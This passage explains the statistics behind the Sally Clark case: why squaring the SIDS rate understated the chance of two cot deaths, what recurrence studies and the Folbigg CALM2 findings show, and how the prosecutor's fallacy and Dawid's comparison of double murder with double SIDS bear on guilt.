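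If 34 percent of births are to families with no risk factors, those families have about 238,000 births a year. At 1 in 73 million, they would have a double SIDS death about once every 300 years. The other families have higher rates, and squaring those rates makes the differences between groups far larger. The table below uses the shares of births estimated by Campbell and colleagues, squares the CESDI rate for each group, and counts every birth as a possible pair, as Meadow did.

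| Risk factors | Share of births | Squared rate | Expected double deaths per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 1 in 73 million | 0.3 |
| One | 47.9% | 1 in 2.6 million | 13 |
| Two | 16.5% | 1 in 355,000 | 33 |
| Three | 1.7% | 1 in 46,000 | 26 |
| All families | 100% | | about 72 |

Meadow's own method therefore predicts about 72 double deaths a century, or one every 17 months, instead of one a century. Families with two or three risk factors have fewer than a fifth of the births but more than four-fifths of the expected double deaths. The total is rough. It would fall to 36 if only half of all births were second or later children, or to 28 if every birth were counted but risk factors were as uncommon as in the most favourable scenario of Campbell and colleagues, but both figures are still far above one.

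Times Higher Education's *Acquittal was just a chance in 73 million* reports that Professor Hill, a mathematician, found five double cot deaths recorded among the 470,000 births in the CESDI study. For that many births, Meadow's calculation predicts fewer than 0.01 double deaths, and the corrected calculation predicts about 0.5. Five is a small count, and some of those deaths may have had causes that the investigators missed, but chance alone would very rarely produce five when the expected number is 0.5.

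## How shared causes make squaring wrong

Hill counted five double deaths in the CESDI study, compared with a prediction of 0.5. That prediction assumes that every family in a group has the same risk. If some families have a higher risk than others in their group, and both babies share it, more families will lose two babies than squaring predicts, even if the first death has no effect on the second baby.

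### Why differences between families matter

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million families each have two babies. In half of the families each baby has a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying, and in the other half each has a 3 in 1,000 risk. We would expect 0.5 families in the low-risk half to lose both babies (500,000 × 1 in a million) and 4.5 in the high-risk half (500,000 × 9 in a million), for a total of five. Squaring the average risk of 2 in 1,000 gives 4 in a million, or four families, which is one too few.

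Squaring the average risk underestimates the chance of two deaths in one family, because a family with three times the risk has nine times the chance of losing both babies. High-risk families therefore raise the overall rate of double deaths more than low-risk families lower it.

Three-quarters of first deaths happen in the high-risk half, so a family that has lost one baby probably belongs to it. The expected risk for that family's second baby is 2.5 in 1,000 (three-quarters of 3 plus one-quarter of 1), up from 2 in 1,000 before anyone knew of the first death. Dawid applied this reasoning to SIDS in his statement for Clark's appeal, explaining that a first death makes it more likely that the baby had some predisposing factor, which a brother or sister may well share.

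Valberg, Stensrud and Aalen (2017), in *The surprising implications of familial association in disease risk*, derive the general rule for any disease. Let p be a family's risk, the same for each of its babies. Assume that among families with the same p, one baby's death does not change the probability of another's. This is an example of conditional independence, which means independence that holds once we take some further fact as given, in this case the family's risk. A family with risk p then has a chance of p² of losing both babies, so for a family picked at random:

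chance of two deaths = average of p²

The variance of p measures how far families' risks spread around the average. It equals the average of p² minus the square of the average, so:

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

Squaring the average risk leaves out the variance. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every family has the same risk, so any difference between families raises the chance of two deaths above the square. Dividing by the square of the average gives the dependence ratio:

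dependence ratio = 1 + variance of p ÷ (average of p)²

In the example, with risks measured per 1,000, the variance is 1 and the square of the average is 4. Double deaths are therefore (4 + 1) / 4 = 1.25 times as common as squaring predicts, which matches the five double deaths where squaring predicted four. A first death raises the expected risk to the next baby by the same factor, from 2 to 2.5 in 1,000.

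### The effect of the three known risk factors

Campbell and colleagues used the CESDI figures to build a model of this kind. They sorted families by how many of the three risk factors they had, then asked how likely a second SIDS death is if those factors stay the same after the first.

They estimated the size of each class by treating the factors as independent, as they had for the 34 percent of families with no factor. They then gave every family in a class the CESDI rate for that number of factors, regardless of which factors the family had. They assumed that, within a class, a first death does not change the risk to the next baby. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the class sizes and rates.

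| Risk factors | Share of families | SIDS deaths per 1,000 births | Share of first deaths | Share of double deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 0.117 | 6% | 0.5% |
| One | 47.9% | 0.62 | 43% | 18% |
| Two | 16.5% | 1.68 | 40% | 45% |
| Three | 1.7% | 4.67 | 11% | 36% |

The average risk is 0.693 per 1,000, or about 1 in 1,440, and squaring it gives a chance of two deaths of about 1 in 2.1 million. Squaring each class's risk first and then averaging gives the correct figure for this model, which is 1.025 per million, or about 1 in 975,000. The dependence ratio, the correct figure divided by the squared average, is about 2.1.

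The recurrence risk, the probability that a later baby dies of SIDS in a family that has already lost one that way, comes to about 1 in 680. It is higher than the 1 in 1,440 risk of a first death because families with two or three factors make up just over half of the families with a first death, but 18 percent of all families.

Treating all families with one factor alike is crude, because smoking raises the risk much more than having a young mother does. Campbell and colleagues therefore tried a second version that used the rate for each factor separately. Multiplying the three increases in risk (6.8, 4.3 and 3.3 times) would make a family with all three factors 97 times as likely to have a SIDS death as a family with none, but the study's figure was 40 times, so they scaled the products down to fit. The results were similar to those of the simpler version.

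Doubling the odds of each risk factor would raise the recurrence risk to 1 in 456, and halving them would lower it to 1 in 1,046. But the risk of a first death would move in the same direction, so the dependence ratio would stay between about 1.9 and 2.3.

If the rates and shares are right and families' circumstances don't change, 2.1 is the lowest the ratio can be for the population as a whole, because the model counts only the differences between the four classes and any difference between families within a class would add to the variance. Campbell and colleagues expected that more risk factors would raise the recurrence risk for families already at high risk. They also compared the model's predictions with the deaths recorded in a later study, and the predictions were somewhat low.

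### The causes that remained after Meadow's adjustment

The ratio of 2.1 comes entirely from the three factors in the CESDI table. Meadow had already allowed for those by using the rate for families with none of them, so the ratio does not show that he was wrong about the Clarks. In the model of Campbell and colleagues, every family with none of the factors has a risk of 1 in 8,543, so the chance of two deaths is 1 in 73 million, exactly as Meadow calculated.

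The Clark brothers shared neither a smoky home nor a low income, so it is a mistake to object that Meadow overlooked these shared causes. Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, an article in a mathematics magazine, explains that the CESDI report gave the squared figure only on the condition that siblings' deaths are independent once the biggest known factors are accounted for. But Joyce starts her own, better figure from the rate for all families, 1 in 1,303. Part of the gap between her result and Meadow's therefore comes from including the poorer and smoking families that he had left out.

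For the Clarks, the relevant question is whether families with none of the three factors still differ in risk. The Royal Statistical Society's objection about unknown genetic or environmental factors concerned such differences, since its 2002 letter compared a bereaved family with an "apparently similar" one. The formula applies within the low-risk class as it does to the whole population, so if p varies among low-risk families, the chance of two deaths is higher than 1 in 73 million.

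How much higher depends on how widely the risks vary, which the CESDI table does not show. To illustrate, suppose that 1 percent of low-risk families have a hidden cause that gives each baby a risk of 5 per 1,000, and that the average for the class is still 0.117. The other 99 percent must then have a risk of about 0.068 per 1,000. The chance of two deaths is:

0.01 × (5 per 1,000)² + 0.99 × (0.068 per 1,000)² = 0.25 per million, or about 1 in 3.9 million

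The chance of two deaths is almost 19 times Meadow's figure, although the chance of one death has not changed. The hidden 1 percent of families would have 43 percent of the first deaths and 98 percent of the double deaths.

The hidden risks in the next table are invented. They average 0.117 per 1,000 in every row, so a study that measured only single deaths could not tell the rows apart.

| Low-risk families with a hidden cause | Their risk per 1,000 | Dependence ratio | Chance of two deaths |
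|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 in 73 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 in 46 million |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 3.6 | 1 in 20 million |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 19 | 1 in 3.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 73 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250 | 460 | 1 in 160,000 |

The last row resembles an inherited disorder that is always fatal in infancy and that each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of inheriting. Such a disorder could be too rare to affect the overall SIDS rate much and still cause nearly all double deaths. Those deaths would count as SIDS only if investigators missed the disorder. The Folbigg Inquiry in Australia examined a mother's convictions over the deaths of her four children. *Recurrence*, a review prepared for the inquiry, reports that an expert at her trial named metabolic disorders and abnormal heart rhythms as possible causes of repeated infant deaths, though the expert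 thought the right tests could exclude them.

In the second row of the table, a hidden cause that gives 1 percent of families nearly nine times the average risk raises the chance of two deaths by only about 60 percent. Valberg and colleagues stress that a shared factor has to be very strong to produce even a moderate link between relatives. In their two-group model, if 1 percent of families are at high risk, those families' risk must be about 12 times everyone else's before one case in a family doubles the expected risk to another member. So the fact that brothers share genes and a home doesn't by itself show that Meadow's figure was badly wrong.

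Some diseases do have very strong shared causes, however. Valberg and colleagues cite testicular cancer, where a man's risk is about 6 times the average if one brother has had it and about 22 times if two have. In their model, this pattern fits a population in which 1 percent of families have about 31 times the risk of the rest. If SIDS followed the same pattern among low-risk families, the chance of two deaths would be about 1 in 12 million. Nobody has shown that it does. The 5 per 1,000 in the worked example also assumes a larger contrast, with the hidden families at 74 times the risk of the others. But the comparison shows that a small group of families could realistically be at very high risk.

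### The case for squaring

Dawid called independence a "very extreme" position that nobody should adopt without justification. He anticipated and rejected a possible defence of Meadow's calculation, that independence is the natural assumption when nobody knows of a link.

The variance formula shows why he called it extreme. Under the model, independence within the low-risk class requires the variance of p to be exactly zero. Every non-smoking family with a waged income and no young mother of two would then have the same risk, whatever its genes, housing and habits. Zero is the lowest possible variance, and an analyst who doesn't know the true value should give a range of answers rather than assume zero. The figure of 1 in 73 million would be at one end of that range.

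Scheurer goes further and says that a prosecutor who uses such a figure must prove independence beyond reasonable doubt. That asks too much, since the criminal standard applies to the charge and not to each piece of evidence. But a side that presents a precise number should have some evidence for the assumption behind it, and the prosecution gave the jury none.

The philosopher Neven Sesardic makes a better argument for squaring in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007). He points out that a first death may change how parents behave. They may watch the next baby constantly, give up smoking and follow medical advice strictly. These changes would lower the second baby's risk, whereas shared causes would raise it. In his view, nobody can tell in advance which effect is larger, so the Royal Statistical Society had no right to say that Meadow's error probably lay in one direction.

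This is a fair criticism of the simple model, which gives both babies the same risk and so ignores any precautions bereaved parents take with the next one. In the population modelled by Campbell and colleagues, those parents would have to cut the next baby's risk by 53 percent to bring the chance of two deaths down to the square of the average risk. In the invented case with a hidden risk of 5 per 1,000, they would have to cut it by about 95 percent. Families like the Clarks also have less room to reduce the risk because nobody in the household smokes, and extra care may do little against an inherited disorder.

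Sesardic's argument also does not justify the figure. If two effects of unknown size act in opposite directions, the dependence ratio could be above or below 1, which is a reason to doubt any precise number, including 1 in 73 million.

Sesardic also argues that whether SIDS deaths in a family are independent is a factual question about babies, on whom Meadow was an expert. Meadow had written in 1997 that SIDS did not seem to involve specific genetic factors, and so there was "no reason to expect recurrence within a family". Sesardic quotes several other specialists who saw little or no extra risk. On this view, Meadow made no mathematical mistake but relied on a medical opinion that many of his colleagues held, and the statisticians who attacked him had strayed outside their own field.

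That may well be a good defence of Meadow's competence, but his reasoning in 1997 has a gap. The absence of known genetic factors does not rule out unknown ones, and it has no bearing on shared surroundings, which the CESDI table showed to matter a great deal. Statisticians were not the only people to raise this objection. The Folbigg Inquiry review reports that Christopher Bacon, a co-author of the CESDI report, concluded in 2008 that genetic and environmental influences may well raise the risk to a later baby by an amount nobody can measure. He concluded this even though he thought most of the published figures for recurrence were too high.

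Sesardic argues that the error hardly matters. From his reading of the recurrence studies, he thinks a first SIDS death is very unlikely to make a second more than four times as probable. Even at four times the risk, the probability of two SIDS deaths would be about 1 in 18 million (1/8,543 × 4/8,543), which he still considers astronomically low.

However, the fourfold limit comes from studies of broad populations and may not hold for families like the Clarks. If low-risk families had the invented hidden cause with a risk of 5 per 1,000, and the other classes in the Campbell model stayed the same, the dependence ratio among low-risk families would rise from 1 to almost 19. The ratio for the whole population would rise only from 2.1 to 2.3, because low-risk families have so few of the deaths. A study of the whole population could therefore find nearly the same ratio whether the chance of two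 deaths in a family like the Clarks was 1 in 73 million or 1 in 4 million.

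## What studies of repeat infant deaths found

Researchers who have followed later babies in bereaved families find that the risk of SIDS is higher after a first death. Estimates from Britain and Denmark are roughly four to eight times the risk in the general population, with wide margins of error. These are averages over all kinds of family, and there is almost no direct evidence for families like the Clarks, who had none of the three CESDI risk factors.

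### The studies before 2008

*How common is repeat sudden infant death syndrome?* (Bacon, Hall and colleagues, 2008) reviewed eight studies published in English since 1970. Their estimates of the risk to a later baby ranged from 1.7 to 10.1 times the risk in the population or a comparison group. The reviewers checked whether each study had counted the deaths accurately, whether doctors had investigated them properly, and whether the comparison families were similar to the bereaved ones. All eight studies had flaws, which the reviewers thought had mostly made the risk look too high.

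According to *SIDS Recurrence Overestimated, Researchers Say*, a Patient Care Online news report on the review, only one study had taken even partial steps to test for inherited diseases, some of which doctors did not yet know about. Only one had taken partial steps to rule out hidden homicide. None had compared bereaved families with other families at similar risk.

These flaws have different consequences for a murder trial. A medical researcher estimating the recurrence risk of true SIDS must leave out deaths from an undiagnosed inherited disease, but a jury deciding between natural death and murder should count them because they are natural too. The lack of similar comparison families, however, matters a great deal for the Clarks, because Meadow had already allowed for smoking, income and the mother's age.

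The reviewers thought that a first SIDS death probably raises the risk of a second by an amount nobody can measure, but that the risk of a second was probably still below 1 in 500. For families with no major risk factors whose first baby's death had been fully investigated, they said the risk might be slightly raised but was still very small. A risk between 1 in 8,543 and 1 in 500 would be consistent with their estimate, and would put the Clarks' chance of two SIDS deaths between 1 in 73 million and 1 in 4.3 million.

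### A test of the Campbell model

Campbell and colleagues built a model from the CESDI rates that assumes a first death does not change the risk of a second SIDS death once the three risk factors are known. They tested it against records of 6,373 babies from CONI, the support scheme for bereaved families that Clark had joined. The scheme had recorded 18 second SIDS deaths. The model predicted 14, with a 95 percent prediction interval of 7 to 21, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

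However, they got 14 by assuming that the risk factors were much more common than among the CESDI controls. For example, they raised the share of households with a smoker from 49 percent to 66 percent. With the CESDI percentages, they reported that the model predicted only 5 deaths, with an interval of 2 to 11, well short of 18. The 5 may be a mistake, because the model's own recurrence risk of 1 in 679 gives about 9 deaths among 6,373 babies. Even with 9 expected, there would be less than a 1 percent chance of 18 or more deaths.

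Campbell and colleagues had no figures for how common the risk factors were in the CONI families, and they called the prediction crude. They noted that the 18 deaths occurred in families with many risk factors. But that does little to justify the higher percentages, because even with the CESDI percentages, the model predicts that about four in five second deaths would occur in families with two or three factors.

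The extra deaths may mean that siblings share causes beyond the three in the model, as the researchers suspected. But CONI began in 1988, before campaigns against putting babies to sleep on their fronts lowered SIDS rates in the 1990s. Some of the babies therefore probably faced a higher baseline risk than the CESDI rates for 1993 to 1996 imply.

Campbell and colleagues concluded that nobody knows how much, if at all, a first SIDS death raises the risk of a second in the same family. They doubted that more studies of this kind would answer the question, because none of the published ones had recorded the risk factors needed to do so.

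### The claim of "ten times"

*Recurrent sudden unexpected death in infancy* (Garstang, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) covers CONI's next 16 years, from 2000 to 2015, when the scheme registered 6,608 live-born babies. In 26 families a registered baby died suddenly and unexpectedly, and three of those families later lost a third child. Dividing 26 by 6,608 gives a rate of 3.93 per 1,000 (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 5.8), or about 1 in 254.

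The researchers described this as ten times the rate in the general population, but they were comparing different kinds of death. Their rate of 3.93 per 1,000 covers all sudden unexpected deaths in infancy (SUDI), including SIDS and deaths that investigators later attributed to illness, accident or homicide. The population rates they used, 0.43 per 1,000 in 2006 and 0.31 in 2016, cover only unexplained deaths. Among the registered babies, 15 deaths remained unexplained, a rate of 2.27 per 1,000, or about five to seven times the population rates.

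Two more adjustments are possible. The 15 deaths include two that were the third in their family, and the researchers left these out when they calculated 3.93. They also classed four deaths as accidental suffocation although the certified cause was SIDS or "unascertained", and national statistics would normally count such deaths as unexplained.

| Deaths counted among later babies | Number | Rate per 1,000 | Ratio to 2006 rate (0.43) | Ratio to 2016 rate (0.31) |
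|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sudden unexpected deaths, one per family | 26 | 3.93 | 9.1 | 12.7 |
| Unexplained deaths | 15 | 2.27 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| Unexplained deaths, without third deaths | 13 | 1.97 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| The same 13, plus the four suffocation deaths | 17 | 2.57 | 6.0 | 8.3 |

The last row is probably the closest to a fair comparison, but it is based on only 17 deaths, so the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 4 or as high as 13. CONI is also voluntary, and Garstang and colleagues thought some of the highest-risk families might have stayed away, which would make the measured rate too low.

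Sesardic had argued that bereaved parents' extra care might cancel out the causes that siblings share. CONI families had regular home visits, breathing monitors and training in life support, yet their babies' risk was still several times the average. The families who lost another baby had often not changed their habits. In all 17 later deaths where the mother was known to have smoked in the earlier pregnancy, she had also smoked in the later one. Women who quit may have avoided a second death, so this doesn't show how many bereaved mothers kept smoking.

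The records also contain likely examples of hidden shared causes. In three families, doctors found a medical cause for the first death only after another baby had died. Another family lost three babies to SIDS, and all three had similar malformations of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, possibly because of a genetic syndrome.

Three of the 26 families with two deaths had a third, a rate about 29 times that of second deaths. The rate should rise like this if a few families have a very high risk. But this rate is based on only three families, and the researchers judged all the deaths in one of them to be probable homicides.

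### The Danish registers

Denmark's national registers cover almost everyone, so a study based on them does not depend on volunteers. *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died* (Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues, 2023) used these registers to study more than 2.6 million births between 1978 and 2016. Of 2,384 siblings of babies who had died of SIDS, eight also died of it, compared with about 1.9 expected from the rates for babies of the same sex and age in the same years. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 4.27, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.13 to 8.53.

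The ratio fell to 3.50 when the researchers also allowed for the mother's age and education, though only roughly, with two groups for each. They had no data on smoking or sleeping position, which could account for much of the remaining difference. Half of the siblings lived in low-income households, compared with a third of all babies.

Glinge and colleagues suspected that genes were partly responsible, because siblings born after 1992, when parents had begun to stop laying babies on their fronts, still had a higher risk. Their ratio was 9.10, but this is based on four deaths and has an interval of 3.42 to 24.25. At most, it suggests that sleeping position was not the whole explanation, since smoking and poverty still ran in families. The researchers accepted that they could not separate the effects of genes from those of surroundings.

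Direct searches for the genes have had mixed results. Glinge and colleagues cite a study of 161 SIDS babies that found possibly harmful variants, mostly linked to heart or metabolic disorders, in 20 percent. A larger study of 427 babies found no gene with a statistically significant link to SIDS.

### The Folbigg family and the CALM2 gene

Kathleen Folbigg, an Australian mother, spent 20 years in prison before evidence of a possible genetic cause helped to free her. According to the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Kathleen Folbigg Chronology of Events* (2023), a jury in New South Wales convicted her in 2003 of the manslaughter of her son Caleb and the murder of her other three children, Patrick, Sarah and Laura. The four children died between 1989 and 1999, aged 19 days to 18 months. A first inquiry in 2019 found no reasonable doubt about her guilt.

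For that inquiry, scientists sequenced the family's DNA. Folbigg and both daughters carried the G114R variant in CALM2, one of three genes for calmodulin, a protein that helps control the heartbeat. Neither son had it. In *The science that unlocked a rare genetic mutation in the Folbiggs* (2023), Hanrahan reports that heart disorders caused by calmodulin variants affect about one person in 35 million.

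A mother who carries such a variant passes it to each child with a probability of one half. If we treat 1 in 35 million as the chance that a girl has the variant, the chance that two sisters both have it is about 1 in 70 million, because when one sister has inherited it, the other's chance is 1 in 2. Squaring 1 in 35 million would instead give about 1 in 1,200 trillion, which is too low by a factor of about 17 million.

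Whether the variant killed the girls is much less clear. Two geneticists who advised the first inquiry classed it as of uncertain significance (Kirk and Buckley, 2019, *Supplementary report regarding CALM2 variant*). Folbigg carried it and was alive in her fifties with normal heart tests, which is hard to reconcile with a variant dangerous enough to kill two small children. Among other patients with calmodulin disorders whose parents had been tested, nearly all had a new variant rather than an inherited one. The youngest death the geneticists could find from a variant in a similar part of the protein was at age four. Most patients' heart problems began during exercise or other stress, whereas the Folbigg children had died during sleep periods.

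However, researchers had found a variant at the same position in CALM3, which makes an identical protein, in a boy who died suddenly at four and his sister, whose heart stopped at five. Kirk and Buckley accepted that this made G114R more likely to be harmful. In 2021 an international team reported laboratory experiments in which G114R disturbed the movement of calcium in cells, much as the CALM3 variant did. The review *Genetic Basis of Brugada Syndrome* describes further experiments where G114R weakened calmodulin's binding to a sodium channel in the heart more than 50-fold. Faults in that channel can cause sudden death during sleep, so this finding would answer one of the objections, but the review calls for more research.

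A mother's good health does not rule the variant out either, because many harmful variants make only some carriers ill. Hanrahan reports that a second inquiry, which began hearings in 2022, heard of a woman without symptoms who had passed a calmodulin variant to five children. Four of them had cardiac arrests or died suddenly, and the fifth was well. But healthy carriers make it harder to prove that a variant is harmful. The study *Accurate interpretation of genetic variants in sudden unexpected death in infancy* describes babies who died suddenly and had suspect heart variants that a healthy parent also carried. Cosmos' *Exceptionally rare calmodulin mutation could lead to cardiac arrests, Folbigg inquiry hears* reports warnings that laboratory tests can give false positives.

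Ten of the 14 heart and genetics experts at the second inquiry thought the variant was at least a reasonably possible cause of the girls' deaths. *Lost in Translation* (2023), an article in the Australian Law Journal, claims "greater than 99% certainty" that it was responsible. That is hard to defend when the other four experts disagreed and Laura also had an inflamed heart muscle, which could have killed her without the variant.

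The law required much less than 99 percent. Thomas Bathurst, the retired judge who led the second inquiry, found a reasonable possibility that the variant had killed both girls, according to The Guardian's *Woman pardoned after 20 years jail for child deaths*. Experts also thought that Patrick might have died of epilepsy, and Bathurst found reasonable doubt on every charge. Folbigg received a pardon in June 2023. The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed her convictions that December (Neilson, 2023, *Decision made on Kathleen Folbigg's conviction*).

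The variant could explain only two of the four deaths, since the boys did not have it. It is also much too rare to affect the recurrence rate in a study of a few thousand families. Nobody could have looked for it at Clark's trial in 1999, because scientists first identified harmful calmodulin variants in 2012. The Royal Statistical Society's warning about unknown genetic factors was therefore realistic, although no one has found such a variant in the Clark family.

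### Homicides in the figures

Undetected homicide can also raise the recurrence rate. If a parent kills two babies and doctors class both deaths as SIDS, the pair looks the same in the figures as two deaths from an inherited disease. A court that used that rate as the chance of a second natural death would count some murders as natural, which would favour the defence.

*Uncertainty in classification of repeat sudden unexpected infant deaths* (Bacon and Hey, 2007) argues that it is misleading to call every unexplained death natural just because nobody has established an unnatural cause. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* reports that the CESDI investigators had significant suspicions of violence in 6.4 percent of their cases that were officially diagnosed as SIDS.

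A few mistakes of this kind could change the results noticeably, because the studies contain so few repeat deaths. If two of the eight Danish siblings had been victims of homicide, for example, the ratio would fall from 4.27 to 3.2.

A second death often prompts suspicion, so investigators may class some natural pairs as homicides. Leaving those pairs out of the count would make the natural recurrence rate too low. In two CONI families, suspicion of homicide arose only after a later death. Garstang and colleagues classed three deaths in one of them as probable homicides, although prosecutors brought no charges. They had grounds besides the repeated deaths, including bleeding in the babies' lungs and long-standing concerns about the family, but such judgments can be wrong. Anyone who relied on the verdicts between 1999 and 2003 would have left the Clark brothers out of a count of natural deaths.

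### Families with no known risk factors

The ratios from Britain and Denmark cannot be applied directly to the Clarks, because they partly reflect smoking and poverty. In the Campbell model, the three known factors alone produce a ratio of about 2.1. If they account for that much of the measured ratios, and all other shared causes raise the ratio equally in every class of family, then the other causes contribute a factor of about 2 to the Danish ratio of 4.27 and about 3 to 4 to the British ratios of 6.0 to 8.3. The chance of two SIDS deaths in a family like the Clarks would then be somewhere between 1 in 36 million and 1 in 18 million.

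These ratios are within the fourfold limit that Sesardic proposed, but the assumption of an equal effect is a guess, and the CONI data can't test it. Of the 14 second deaths that the model predicted, only about 0.02 would be in families with none of the three factors. If such families had the invented hidden cause that makes double deaths 19 times as common, the prediction would rise by about 0.4 of a death.

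Garstang and colleagues also recorded whether mothers smoked in pregnancy. About 3,500 of the registered babies had mothers who did not, and four of those babies died without explanation. That is about 1 in 880, nearly six times the CESDI rate of 1 in 5,041 for households without a smoker. If 1 in 880 were the risk to the Clarks' second baby, the chance of two deaths would be about 1 in 7.5 million.

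That estimate is very rough. Some of the 3,500 families had other risk factors, such as a father who smoked or no waged income, which would make the rate too high for the Clarks. Because there were only four deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.9 per 1,000.

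## Comparing the explanations for two deaths

Even if the squaring were valid and the chance of two SIDS deaths in a family like the Clarks were 1 in 73 million, that figure would not show that Sally Clark killed her sons. Among 73 million such families with two babies each, we would expect one to lose both to SIDS. A prosecutor could accurately cite the same figure at that mother's trial, even though she was innocent.

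Jurors who took that figure as the chance of her innocence would commit the prosecutor's fallacy, as in Collins. They would be confusing the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent with the probability that the accused is innocent given the evidence. In Clark's case, the first probability is tiny because few families lose two babies. The second also depends on how often mothers kill two babies, and the jury heard nothing about that.

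Meadow gave the jury a probability for two SIDS deaths and left them to draw their own conclusion. Times Higher Education reported that Ray Hill, the mathematician who counted the double deaths in the CESDI study, thought the jurors drew the wrong one and that this played a crucial part in the conviction. Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, so nobody can confirm this. But Dawid noted that nobody at the trial asked how the jury should use the number.

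### Two murders are rare too

Dawid thought the trial had invited the reasoning that, because the chance of two babies in one family both dying of SIDS is minute, we can rule out SIDS, which leaves murder. He replied that the same reasoning would rule out murder, because families in which someone murders two babies are also extremely rare. It would even prove that the deaths never happened, since very few families lose two babies from any cause.

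Dawid treated murder exactly as Meadow had treated SIDS. England and Wales had 649,489 live births in 1996, and official figures later recorded 14 of those babies as murdered in their first year, or about 1 in 46,392. Squaring that gives 1 in 2,152,224,291 for two murders in one family. (Dawid's text prints 4 instead of 14 in the multiplication, but the result uses 14.) Meadow's method makes two murders 29 times less likely than two SIDS deaths. By the logic of the trial, a jury could practically exclude the possibility that Clark had murdered her sons.

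Dawid used the figure of 1 in 2.15 billion to show that a court has to compare the explanations with each other. He did not offer it as a serious estimate, since squaring a murder rate is as doubtful as squaring a SIDS rate. He also made up a second set of numbers, in which the chance of two SIDS deaths in a family is 1 in 5 million and the chance of two murders is 1 in 15 million. Among 150 million families just like the Clarks, about 30 would lose both babies to SIDS and about 10 would lose both to murder. If no other cause is possible, Clark's family is one of those 40. Before anyone looks at the medical evidence, the probability of murder is 10/40, or one quarter.

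The medical evidence then changes the odds. Dawid supposed that the signs the doctors found would appear in 1 in 20 cases of double murder and 1 in 100 cases of double SIDS, which makes the likelihood ratio 5. The prior odds of murder against SIDS were 1 to 3, so they become 5 to 3, and the probability of murder rises to five eighths, or 62.5 percent. Ten times as many families make the result easier to see:

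| | Two SIDS deaths | Two murders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per family | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 15 million |
| Families expected among 1.5 billion | 300 | 100 |
| Share that would show the medical signs | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Families with two deaths and the signs | 3 | 5 |

Five of the eight families that fit everything known are murder cases, which makes the probability of murder 62.5 percent. No court should convict on that probability. Dawid stressed that all these figures were artificial and formed no part of his evidence.

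Making both chances in the top row a hundred times smaller would not change the answer, because it depends only on their ratio. An error in the SIDS figure alone would change it, so squaring the chance of a single SIDS death could mislead even a jury that understood the prosecutor's fallacy. With two murders at 1 in 15 million and two SIDS deaths at Meadow's 1 in 73 million, the probability of murder before the medical evidence would be 83 percent instead of 25. Studies of later babies suggest two possible chances for two SIDS deaths if shared causes affect all families equally. With the higher of these, 1 in 18 million, the probability of murder would be 55 percent.

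The answer also depends on which explanations are compared. Clark would have been guilty of murder even if she had killed only one of the boys. Dawid's parody uses rates of 1 in 8,543 for SIDS and 1 in 46,392 for murder. At those rates, and if all the deaths are independent, one SIDS death and one murder, in either order, are about 11 times as likely as two murders. Two SIDS deaths are 29 times as likely as two murders but only about 2.5 times as likely as at least one murder.

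Dawid's illustration also left out natural deaths with an identifiable cause, such as the infection that may have killed Harry. Giving that explanation any weight lowers the probability of murder.

### How often parents kill twice

Setting realistic prior odds requires estimating how likely a parent who has killed one baby is to kill the next. In *Multiple sudden infant deaths* (2004), Hill set out to weigh coincidence against other explanations for repeated deaths. According to Sesardic, who disputes the results, Hill began with about 30 infant homicides a year among 650,000 births in England and Wales, or 1 in 21,700. Hill then put the chance of a second homicide after a first at 1 in 128, using a study of families who volunteered.

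Multiplying the probability of a first homicide by the probability of a second given the first yields about 1 in 2.8 million for two homicides in one family. If the two were independent, the probability would be 1 in 21,700 squared, or about 1 in 471 million, so the dependence ratio for homicide is about 170 on Hill's figures. Even the highest estimates of the ratio for SIDS are far lower. The high ratio for homicide makes sense because most parents would never kill a baby, and one who has done so is not typical.

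A single SIDS death, at 1 in 1,303, is nearly 17 times as common as a single homicide. The gap narrows for two deaths because homicide is much more likely to recur than SIDS. If a first SIDS death multiplies the next baby's risk by four, the chance of two SIDS deaths is about 1 in 424,000, which is 6.6 times the chance of two homicides. If a first SIDS death doesn't change the risk, the chance is 1 in 1.7 million, which is still higher than the chance of two homicides, though not by much.

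Joyce's article in Plus Magazine used an early version of Hill's work, which estimated that brothers and sisters of a SIDS baby were 10 to 22 times more likely than average to die the same way. She took the risk for the second baby to be 1 in 100, which made the probability of two SIDS deaths about 1 in 130,000. The later British and Danish studies support a lower probability, so her figure makes the comparison too favourable to Clark.

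All these figures describe the whole population. For families like the Clarks, the comparison favours the defence less, because SIDS is about six and a half times rarer among them. Infant homicide is also rarer in such families, but Sesardic could not find a reliable rate. If homicide falls in the same proportion and Hill's figure of 1 in 128 for a second killing still holds, two homicides have a chance of about 1 in 18 million. Two SIDS deaths, at between 1 in 36 million and 1 in 18 million, would then be between half as likely as two homicides and equally likely. A hidden shared cause of the kind the Royal Statistical Society had in mind could make two SIDS deaths more likely than two homicides again.

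### Counting the causes of second deaths

Researchers can also estimate the odds by investigating each second death in a group of bereaved families. Robert Carpenter, a medical statistician, and his colleagues did this for CONI in a 2005 Lancet paper. Of 6,373 babies who had completed the programme by the end of 1999, 57 died, and 48 of those deaths were unexpected while nine were inevitable. The researchers interviewed families, reviewed autopsies and discussed each case. They also looked again at the earlier death.

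Two families lost two babies while in the programme, so the unexpected deaths included 46 first deaths. The team judged 40 of these natural and 6 probable homicides, a ratio of 6.7 (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 19.4). The count closest to Dawid's comparison covers both deaths in each family. Eighteen families had two SIDS deaths and 2 had probable double homicides, a ratio of 9.0. The confidence interval, 2.2 to 80, is very wide because there were only two families in the double homicide group.

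In the press release *repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes*, carried by Newswise, Carpenter concluded that 80 to 90 percent of second deaths are natural. He thought the study had probably included most of the families with two or three sudden unexpected deaths in recent years.

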